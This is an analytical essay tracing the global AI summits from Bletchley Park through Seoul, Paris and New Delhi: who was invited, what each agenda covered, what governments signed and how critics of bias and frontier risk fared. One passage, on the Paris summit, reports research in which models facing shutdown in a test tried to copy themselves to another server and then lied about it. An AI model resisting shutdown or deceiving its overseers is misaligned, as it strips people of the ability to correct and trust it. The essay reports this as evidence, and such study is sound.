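Just before the Seoul summit, an interim version came out of the report on the state of the science that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and put both bias and loss of control under malfunctions.

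The report's chapter on risks has about two pages on bias and about three each on loss of control and jobs. A later chapter has another three pages on technical ways to make models fairer. So the report gave roughly equal space to subjects that the scope paper had treated very differently.

It also called bias "a well-evidenced problem" that nobody had solved and that could affect health care, recruitment and lending. The experts thought many people could lose their current jobs, though many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. There was broad agreement that existing models could not escape human control, and no strong evidence that they made biological weapons easier to obtain.

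Critics of the 2023 summit could fairly say that they had ranked the evidence the same way. This ranking did not settle what governments should do first, because evidence about a new technology can change quickly. Less than a year later, according to METR, OpenAI judged that one of its systems, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

The report still covered general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best models of the day, a boundary the critics had objected to. Bengio acknowledged that narrow systems could also cause serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions, and said a short timetable had forced the choice. Software like the Dutch benefits system therefore remained outside the report's main subject.

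Some critics helped to write the report or advised on it. Deborah Raji of Mozilla was in the writing group, and Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, who had both signed the attendees' statement, were senior advisers. None of the contributors represented a trade union. The critics may have helped to secure the report's coverage of bias, but so may the government-nominated panel, which commented on the report's scope from the start.

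### A shorter list, with more companies than critics

The published lists of participants give the clearest measure of access. The Seoul figures come from a second page, also titled UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024):

| Organisations listed | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral bodies | 7 | 3 |
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | 9 |
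| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |

Academic and civil-society bodies had slightly outnumbered industry at Bletchley Park, but at Seoul there were half as many of them. The Seoul meeting was short and partly virtual, which explains the smaller guest list but not the change in balance. One likely reason for that change is the company commitments, which 14 of the 18 industry participants had signed.

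The nine bodies were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute, Humane Intelligence, Mila and two Korean universities. Only the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI models, worked mainly on AI's effects on people and society. The nine again included no trade union, and no Korean campaign group either.

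Some of those absent from Seoul had chosen not to attend. According to CSIS, the organisers used the same invitation list as in 2023, in which case many groups must have declined. Mozilla's head of public policy told reporters she had stayed away to concentrate on the summit in France, according to The Asia Business Daily. Even so, a government that had promised to include a wide range of people could have looked for others to fill the places.

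### Complaints from both sides

The day before the summit, 25 prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, argued in the journal *Science* that governments had done far too little about extreme risks since Bletchley Park. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarised their case. They thought AI might outperform people across many critical fields in the 2020s or 2030s. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The American AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

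The scientists wanted compulsory risk assessments, enforced with penalties, and a requirement that developers show their systems are safe. Strict rules would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to require licences for the most capable future systems or halt their development.

These demands were close to those of the civil-society guests at Bletchley Park, who had also wanted binding rules and independent tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar complaint that month. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported its argument that voluntary testing suited companies better than the public, because companies prioritized safety problems that might damage their reputations. Critics shared the view that voluntary promises would not prevent harm, even when they differed about which harms mattered most.

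Korean campaigners also wanted governments to address both kinds of harm. In the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), groups including lawyers, health campaigners and digital-rights organisations called international discussion of AI's risks worthwhile and urged governments to write robust norms for both safety and human rights. A coalition later complained in the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights* that the science ministry had excluded civil society from work on Korea's AI law.

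Others thought the agenda had become too wide, and CSIS saw "some merit" in their criticism that the extra topics had diluted what made the first summit unusual among the many international meetings on AI. The wider agenda therefore disappointed some supporters of the original focus and gave critics of that focus little of what they wanted.

### Why the hosts widened the agenda

South Korean officials explained the new aims mainly as a way to balance the discussion. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, said that participants would discuss AI's "positive aspects" as well as its risks, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). Wang wanted more attention to benefits, whereas the open letter's signatories thought Bletchley Park had paid too little attention to harm.

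In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) also cited the Digital Bill of Rights, which his government had announced in September 2023, a month before the open letter. Its five principles are freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation were two of the summit's three aims, and Yoon's wish for everyone to enjoy AI's benefits, wherever they lived and whatever they earned, resembles the principle of solidarity.

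National ambition also played a part. Yoon's government wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and his office presented the summit as proof of the country's determination to lead (The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*). Yoon and Sunak wrote in a joint newspaper article that governments could promote innovation by investing in computing and research and by not over-regulating start-ups (The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*). Many of the open letter's supporters wanted stronger rules, so adding innovation moved the agenda further from their position.

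None of these explanations mentions the 2023 criticism. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) credited South Korea with broadening the discussion. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said in the British press release that Britain and the industry had paid more attention to bias and misinformation since Bletchley Park, but he did not say why. Computer Weekly came closest to making the connection when it mentioned the open letter alongside the leaders' promise to include more people, but it did not claim that the letter had led to the promise.

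The criticism may have made Britain more willing to accept a broader agenda, but South Korea had its own reasons to propose one. France was already planning an even broader agenda. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their meeting, which they had renamed the AI Action Summit.

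## February 2025: Paris drops "safety" from the name

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. At Bletchley Park, France had agreed to hold the next full summit on AI safety, but its organisers renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, whom President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of the preparations, explained the change in July 2024 on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that "safety" tended to focus attention on risks, which kept people from being "on the front foot". She preferred "action" because, after two summits, governments had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

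Bouverot had a doctorate in AI and had just co-chaired a commission advising Macron on the subject. She wanted to take stock of companies' voluntary commitments rather than collect more, and said the summit should not be a conversation only "for the happy few". She asked what talk of frontier models meant to citizens around the world, and said she would rather discuss how AI might detect cancer or change education.

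Bouverot's remark about the happy few could have come from the 2023 open letter, but its signatories would not have shared her objection to the word "safety", because they wanted governments to pay more attention to harm. When the podcast's host asked how much she worried about bias, she replied that it was also a problem in the real world, then talked about how few women worked in AI and her wish for gender-balanced photographs of the summit. Her answer, brief and given in a friendly interview, did not address software that treats people unfairly.

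Shortly before the Paris summit, Bouverot was blunter about the British focus, saying Bletchley Park had happened during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that there was no evidence of AI escaping human control. Banners in the main hall in Paris read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

This went too far. In December 2024 Apollo Research had reported that leading models, when told in a fictional scenario that they faced shutdown, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. These artificial tests were evidence that a model might try to escape, though they did not show that one could. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) pointed out that France had itself addressed existential risks in a joint declaration with China in May 2024.

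Bouverot also said that France had not caused the change in the global discussion of AI, but was happy that people were now talking about AI's tangible effects. The critics of 2023 had helped start that discussion, so they may have influenced the French agenda indirectly.

### The five themes and the consultation

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the five themes, which the organisers described more fully in the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*:

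- **Public-interest AI:** shared data, open tools and training for people outside the few companies that dominated the technology.
- **The future of work:** changes to jobs, and the use of algorithms to manage workers.
- **Innovation and culture:** faster adoption of AI, together with copyright and payment for artists.
- **Trust in AI:** safety, security, malicious use, disinformation and discrimination.
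- **Global governance:** better coordination of the main international initiatives on AI, in which 119 countries had no part.

The main programme in Paris included work and the creative industries, which Britain had kept to the margins in 2023. Frontier safety, Britain's entire agenda, was now grouped with several other risks under one theme.

The French also consulted far more people than the British had:

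| Form of consultation | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Online public consultation, 16 September to 4 November 2024 | 11,661 people, who made 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes |
| Expert consultation | More than 200 people from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations |
| Working groups on the five themes, from summer 2024 | More than 700 people from governments, companies, research and campaign groups |
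| Five meetings for civil society | More than 500 organisations |

The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* called this the most extensive consultation before any global AI summit. The non-profit ran the expert part, so it was describing its own work, but no consultation before the Bletchley Park or Seoul summits was nearly as extensive. Campaigners also had a substantial place in some working groups. The trust group included about 50 civil-society organisations and 30 companies. The governance group had 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society organisations, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its chairs, Singh and Verdier.

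The public still could not choose the summit's topics. French officials had described their five topics by the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, four months before the online consultation opened. But the consultation's question, how to shape AI "to serve the public good", was broad enough for people to raise almost anything.

The report on the results, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), classed an idea as popular if more than 60% of votes favoured it. Popular ideas included stronger laws, protection against job losses, more research on bias, limits on AI in recruitment and weapons, and keeping AI under human control. The last of these covered 34 proposals, and one participant urged governments to "control AI before it controls us". Participants were divided over a complete ban on AI. They were volunteers, not a random sample, so the votes are a poor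 measure of public opinion. But like the People's Panel in 2023, the participants worried about both jobs and loss of control.

### Who was in the room

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The first day was a forum at the Grand Palais, with talks and round tables for officials, executives, researchers, artists and campaigners. That evening Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for heads of government and a few leading figures in AI. On the second day the leaders met in a plenary session, and the organisers also invited "high-level guests" from companies, civil society and international organisations. Businesses and investors had their own event that day at Station F, a start-up centre across the city.

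Access was much wider than at Bletchley Park, though the hosts still selected the guests. According to the press kit, they invited people for their "commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". Britain had looked for people who had already worked on frontier AI, which made it hard for a union to qualify. France's criterion was looser, but officials could have used it to exclude someone who disliked the summit's aims, though there is no sign that they did.

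Those who attended did not always take part in the same discussion. CSIS observed that companies and investors came to show products and find business, while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". About 100 side events took place over roughly ten days. Linda Griffin of Mozilla thought the French had done well at "broadening the tent". She told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that the freest conversations were at the side events, where people could voice their anger at the concentration of the AI market.

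### What the governments signed

The governments' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI had many more signatories than the texts agreed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories.

The governments wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for a global reflection that would include human-rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. They also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and hoped AI would improve working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual European term for talks between employers, unions and governments. According to the Partnership on AI, a separate pledge at the summit covered the rights of data enrichment workers, such as people who label examples for AI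 systems to learn from.

They welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They called this the first summit discussion of AI and energy, although ministers had covered the subject at Seoul. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration". Amba Kak had warned leaders at Bletchley Park about the power of a few companies, but France had its own reason to raise the subject, since its leading AI company, Mistral, competed with much larger American ones.

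The Paris summit statement gave frontier risk very little space. It commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". It did not mention frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

The other side of the 2023 dispute gained less than the title suggests. The text does not mention bias, discrimination or surveillance, and offers no remedy to people an algorithm has treated unfairly. It is weaker on bias than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at least said the problem needed attention. CSIS also found few concrete actions to support the statement's aims.

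RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described the same pattern in the discussions. Organisations gave presentations on new security threats and companies' safety policies in hotels around Paris, and the latest international scientific report on AI safety was discussed in a back room. There was also notably little discussion of current harms, which required "no flights of fancy". France had widened the agenda mostly by adding benefits, investment and new policy areas, so both kinds of risk received less attention.

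### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders on the second day, in his first major speech abroad. Reuters reported that he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript published as The Spectator's *Read*. An Associated Press report published by Value the Markets, *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, described his opening as a jibe at Kamala Harris's 2023 speech, though his words referred to the title of Sunak's summit.

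Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the European Union's laws on online content and data protection and, according to CSIS, left before European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke. He also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, a warning DW linked to the new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Workers were one of the few subjects he shared with the critics of 2023, and he wanted American workers to have a central role in decisions about how AI is used. He did not repeat Harris's call for regulation.

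The United States did not sign the statement and declined to explain why, according to the Law Gazette. According to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, Politico reported that the US objected to wording on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS also mentioned American dislike of the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation. These explanations fit Vance's speech, but they come from press reports, not the American government.

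Britain also refused to sign the statement. Keir Starmer's Labour government had replaced Sunak's in July 2024. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that, according to a spokesman, the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A minister gave the same explanation in a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

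The objection about security has a clear basis, because the governments left the weapons and cyberattacks that worried Britain in 2023 out of the statement. The objection about governance is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration had also been short on practical detail. A specialist at the French institute Ifri said the declaration had gone "roughly in the same direction", and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the Paris statement the British government disagreed with.

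Downing Street denied following Washington and said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Britain did have reason to avoid a quarrel, since President Trump was about to put tariffs on its steel. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Both explanations could be true, and the public statements do not show how much each one mattered.

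A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain also refused because Paris had taken a different approach from the 2023 summit. If so, Britain was partly objecting to France's move away from the framing that the open letter had attacked. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI.

### Public interest and French industry

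At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and other AI projects over the coming years. Von der Leyen then announced €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, a group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission's own initiative would add €50 billion.

Macron also launched Current AI, a foundation to widen access to good data, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Its supporters included the governments of France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, charitable foundations, Google and the software company Salesforce. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that Macron had "changed the weather" by presenting AI as a public asset. Others wanted to know what "public interest" meant. Nyalleng Moorosi of the DAIR Institute,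 a research group critical of the AI industry, warned that "public AI" could still run on private companies' computers under contracts that left the ownership of public data unclear. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute expected the funders to have conflicting aims for the foundation.

Much of this agenda matched what the critics had asked for in 2023, notably the sessions on work and culture, the public consultation and the concern about the power of a few companies. But French interests also explain much of it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that France would need to persuade others that its concerns were "not simply about protecting" its own AI companies. Shared data and open models might help a Kenyan hospital, but they would also help European developers compete with OpenAI.

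France was open about its industrial motive. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* devotes four pages to French strengths in AI, including plentiful nuclear electricity and a planned law to speed up permits for data centres. Macron promoted the country's electricity supply in his speech with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". According to Neuillé, France had also joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the European Union's AI Act for companies such as Mistral. Mistral had not signed the AI Pact, a voluntary European pledge on transparency and risk assessment, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation.

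The clearest conflict with the critics was over law. Macron told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, but he also wanted simpler ones, and von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape". The open letter had complained that companies were shaping the rules, and in Paris the leaders offered those companies lighter rules and a great deal of money. A year later, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) described the summit as a move from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

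### Two disappointed camps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley Park. People worried about extreme risks thought governments had lost their sense of urgency just as the technology sped up. CSIS agreed that frontier models had become far more capable since 2023 and that the need for safeguards had grown with them. The Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious.

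They had a strong case about the summits' record. At Seoul, governments had promised to work out thresholds for severe risks, and companies had promised to publish safety policies before the French summit. CSIS reports that many companies had done so, yet none presented its policy at the main event. Paris was the natural place for governments to question those policies, but they mostly did not. They could not blame a lack of material, because Yoshua Bengio's full scientific report, with contributions from about 100 experts, had come out only a week earlier.

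The lack of binding rules disappointed rights groups most. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies AI and law, asked which "red tape" the leaders meant, since many areas had no law on AI. She was worried when the European Union dropped a planned AI liability directive soon after the summit, because the directive would have helped people harmed by AI seek redress in court. Griffin said that profits for a handful of the biggest companies were not "innovation and growth for the rest of us". Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance told New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* that some participants thought ethics and human rights had lost priority.

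Paris was an improvement on 2023 for unions in that they had taken part in the expert consultation, and Bouverot had said that nobody could change work "against the unions". But governments agreed only to observe and share good practice. An observatory that reports impossible shifts set by warehouse software cannot give workers the right to challenge them.

The two camps disagreed about the agenda but had similar views about enforcement. After the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) and The Future Society asked 44 civil-society organisations to rank ten ways of governing AI. Legally binding "red lines", meaning uses or systems that nobody may build or deploy, were among the most strongly supported options. The sample was small, but the result resembles the joint statement that the AI Now Institute and a think tank focused on extreme risks signed in 2023.

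According to The American Bazaar, Bouverot later argued that universal agreement was unrealistic and that coalitions of willing countries and organisations could make progress without it. Such coalitions are a sensible way to share data or measure energy use, but they are less suited to setting rules for companies, because the companies most in need of rules are the least likely to volunteer.

### Britain's institute gives up bias

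Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly reported that the government said the institute would no longer consider bias or freedom of expression, and would concentrate on the security of the technology.

This reversed one of the few ways the British programme had taken up the critics' concerns. The institute's original remit had included bias, and its predecessor had demonstrated at Bletchley Park that a model showed class bias.

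Giving up work on bias left a gap by the government's own earlier reasoning, even though ministers could reply that existing regulators deal with discrimination. Matt Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that the institute could contribute something unique on general-purpose AI, and a biased chatbot is that kind of system.

The institute kept working on the risk of losing control of AI, and later backed the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act according to people's goals. Britain had now dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, as France had from its summit's. But France had added so many subjects that extreme risks almost disappeared from the agenda, whereas Britain kept those risks and narrowed its institute's work by removing a present harm.

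### How AlgorithmWatch treats long-term risk

The French had dismissed talk of existential risk as science fiction. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights, took a more careful position that September. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the group took short-term and long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. But they objected to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy.

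Their main target was longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Longtermists often multiply the chance of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. Suppose a trillion people might live in the future. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then counts as saving a million lives, which is more than almost any new hospital could save. Loi and colleagues raised three objections to this way of reasoning:

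- It treats AGI as something that is coming anyway, when societies could decide whether and how to build it.
- The probabilities are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses, so the results look more exact than they are.
- It appears neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it gives little weight to dignity and rights, which are hard to express as numbers.

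Loi and colleagues also suggested that longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. For example, rights violations might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. This gives rights groups a reason to care about catastrophe without changing their daily work, and it develops the open letter's brief claim that fixing today's problems prepares for future ones. They acknowledged that the idea needed more empirical research.

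The argument works better against longtermism than against frontier safety in general. People can fear an AI disaster without a theory about trillions of future people, because one that killed people alive today would be bad enough. Clifford had defended the British summit by pointing to models due within a year. Governments also have to make personal judgments about unprecedented events, because even ignoring a risk depends on a judgment that it is small.

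Loi and colleagues also charged that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. Research grants don't threaten profits, but prominent safety advocates had also demanded a pause and a licensing system, either of which would cost companies a great deal.

AlgorithmWatch said it was open to forecasting and other quantitative methods, as long as they did not push aside justice and autonomy. Its proposals included assessing how a system affects fundamental rights, researching chatbots during elections, and investigating data centres and the people who train AI. It also wanted "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" but did not specify what they should be, and its examples all concerned systems already in use.

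## February 2026 to now: New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi. It opened on 16 February 2026, and the organisers extended it by a day to the 21st after heavy crowds. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South. By "impact", officials meant practical results for ordinary people. The electronics and IT ministry wrote in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public* that it wanted AI to solve "real-world problems" and improve lives.

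*The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay published by the AI Now Institute a month before the New Delhi summit, identified two Indian ambitions behind the event. India wanted to lead the Global South on AI, building on its 2023 presidency of the G20. It also wanted to offer a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches, with technology that served the public before companies or the state. India's model for this was the digital infrastructure it had already built, including the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payments system.

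They doubted that the model matched its description. Google Pay and PhonePe, which Walmart owns, dominated payments on UPI, and automated welfare decisions had kept people from getting benefits, with little accountability. India was also courting foreign companies while seeking more independence from them. By 20 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026).

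The 2023 open letter had little influence on these motives. A government looking for investment and diplomatic standing would have wanted a summit about AI's benefits regardless of what British unions thought of Bletchley Park. India did ask who gains from AI, which the letter's signatories also cared about, but they were more concerned with who was being hurt.

### Seven themes and a voluntary declaration

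Officials divided the programme into seven themes, which they called chakras, and set up a working group of countries for each. The declaration that governments agreed on 19 February is organised around the same themes. The Embassy of India in Belgrade published the full text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Theme | What governments wanted | What they noted or recognised |
|---|---|---|
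| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI for every country | A charter on spreading access to AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wider use of AI, including open-source applications | A platform for copying successful uses elsewhere |
| Secure and trusted AI | Secure systems, voluntary measures by industry and policies that enable innovation | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
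| Science | More research infrastructure and collaboration | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Better access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging practices |
| Human capital | Training for workers and officials, and public understanding of AI | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Systems that use less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

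The main subject is access to AI. Governments wanted every country to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI", which matters a good deal to a country with few data centres or engineers of its own. But they promised no money or computing power in the text. They mostly "took note" of projects that others could join if they wished, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The governments did not mention rights, bias, discrimination or surveillance in the declaration. They covered workers' need for new skills, but not software that sets workers' shifts or dismisses them. They also left out extreme risks and any other harm that AI had caused or might cause, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The closest passage is one on security, in which they agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential" security aspects "remains important".

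### How many signed, and how many came

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the total rose over several days. The National (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 22 February. The embassy's list has 89 names: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. It includes Bangladesh, which joined late, but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. According to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined 88 earlier signatories, bringing the total to 91.

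The final count is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. An Indian government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), also gives the total as 91 "countries and international organizations". Reports of 91 nations or more than 90 countries count the two organisations as countries.

China signed the New Delhi declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Washington had little to object to this time, because the text contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable", the words the Americans had reportedly objected to a year earlier, and governments promised to respect national sovereignty as they worked towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier position, because its objections to the Paris statement apply equally to the New Delhi declaration.

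The attendance figures of 300,000 and 600,000 measure different things. Partway through the week, Vaishnaw said that more than 300,000 people had registered and nearly 250,000 had toured the exhibition, most of them under 30, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why*. On 20 February he said the exhibition had had more than 500,000 visitors. The ministry later put in-person attendance at about 600,000.

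The figure of 300,000 was a count of registrations before the summit ended, and 600,000 is the official total. Neither is a good measure of participation in the debate about AI. The total counts visitors to a trade exhibition, so it isn't comparable with the 150 or so delegates at Bletchley Park, which was a diplomatic meeting. Shortly before the summit, the Deccan Herald reported that over 30,000 participants from more than 100 countries were expected, which may be closer to the number who came for the discussions.

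### Open doors and closed rooms

Even so, access was wider in New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo reported that Alondra Nelson, who had signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley Park, welcomed it as the first summit of the series not limited to invited guests. The Indian government also set up expert groups and gave accreditation to events run by outside organisations. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government made civil-society sessions part of the official programme.

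Researchers and campaigners from poorer countries gained most. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and human-rights groups, worked with a centre at National Law University Delhi to pay for four dozen academics and civil-society experts to travel to the summit. The alliance's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes two days of meetings the partners held there. Nearly 300 people came on the first day and more than 400 on the second, which the summit's organisers recognised as an official satellite event. This partly answered Linda Bonyo, who had asked at the AI Fringe about African lawyers without visas.

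Nelson found it paradoxical that the New Delhi summit was open to the public but kept civil-society organisations out of its main discussions, which the heads of the big technology companies attended on the fourth day. She added that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, so some people who should have been there could not come. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, alongside Karen Hao, who wrote a critical book about OpenAI. The organisers had put the panel in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

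Hickok and colleagues made the same complaint, writing that the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives. They thought India had "granted" outside groups a place without negotiating its terms. Their criticism is more convincing because all four writers work for the two bodies behind the satellite event and so had some reason to speak well of the arrangements. The presence of so many leaders would explain tight security and a short guest list, but not why company executives were on the list and campaigners were not.

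Before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, who directs the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, examined its published programme in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). He found that government bodies, including state IT departments and allied technical and academic institutions, were involved in organising about 40% of the 793 public events. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%, which left about a quarter for everyone else. Company executives had their own round table and leaders had a plenary session, but labour leaders, human-rights defenders and marginalised communities had nothing of comparable rank.

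Gupta also reported that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" were common throughout the programme, while "human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "bias", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. He called this a rough analysis and gave no figures for individual terms, so it shows a tendency at most. Titles are also an imperfect guide to what people say in a session. The figures on who organised events are better evidence, because organisers normally choose the speakers and the questions.

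Amnesty International, which had signed the 2023 open letter, gave the harshest verdict. In its *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, senior director Erika Guevara Rosas said that world leaders had praised India's technology while concerns about human rights were "papered over". Those concerns included systems that Amnesty had investigated in the state of Telangana. In 2024 it documented how an automated system there had excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing, and in 2021 it investigated face recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital.

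Amnesty had made the same point about Bletchley Park, with British and Dutch examples. Guevara Rosas also said that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights had been "woefully absent from the start". That is accurate for the sessions where leaders met and for the declaration, but not for attendance, since hundreds of people from these groups were in New Delhi that week.

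Two campaigners wrote the Deccan Herald article before the summit began: Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter. They welcomed "democratisation" as an official theme but objected that officials seemed to mean more users and more markets. "Participation without power is performance," they wrote. A farmer who gets a chatbot in her own language, for example, has access to AI but no say in whether the state uses it to decide her benefits.

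Kapoor and Davies also wanted communities to evaluate AI in several languages, and they proposed audits similar to the social audits in some Indian government schemes, in which the people a programme is meant to serve help check how officials have run it. This is more specific than most proposals for public participation. It would suit a welfare algorithm well, but would be less useful for testing whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid.

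### Whether to take part at all

The AI Now Institute had sent its director, Amba Kak, to address leaders at Bletchley Park. In January 2026, she and her co-authors, including Kapoor, asked about the next summit, "Should we even engage?"

Deshmukh and colleagues argued for staying away partly because campaigns against AI companies were having most effect at national level and, for data centres, in individual towns, so a week in New Delhi might take people away from more useful work. They also said that governments organised the summits opaquely, consulted outsiders only as a formality, and changed the agenda to suit each host and the companies. They argued that when governments celebrate voluntary promises, they can create an illusion of progress while businesses carry on as before.

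They argued for going because summits attract attention that critics can use. Their main example was Bletchley Park. They said the British government had concentrated on existential risks, yet the event "ended up spurring heated debate" about existing harms. France's theme of public-interest AI had likewise given campaigners a chance to talk about the power of the largest companies, although journalists remembered President Macron's boasts about French industry.

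The claim about Bletchley Park is plausible. The open letter got unions and rights groups onto the main television news because the government's narrow agenda gave reporters a story. A letter about algorithmic dismissal would probably not have been covered there in an ordinary week. But the summit brought a bigger audience to a debate that was already years old, and Kamala Harris had taken up the critics' central argument before the letter appeared.

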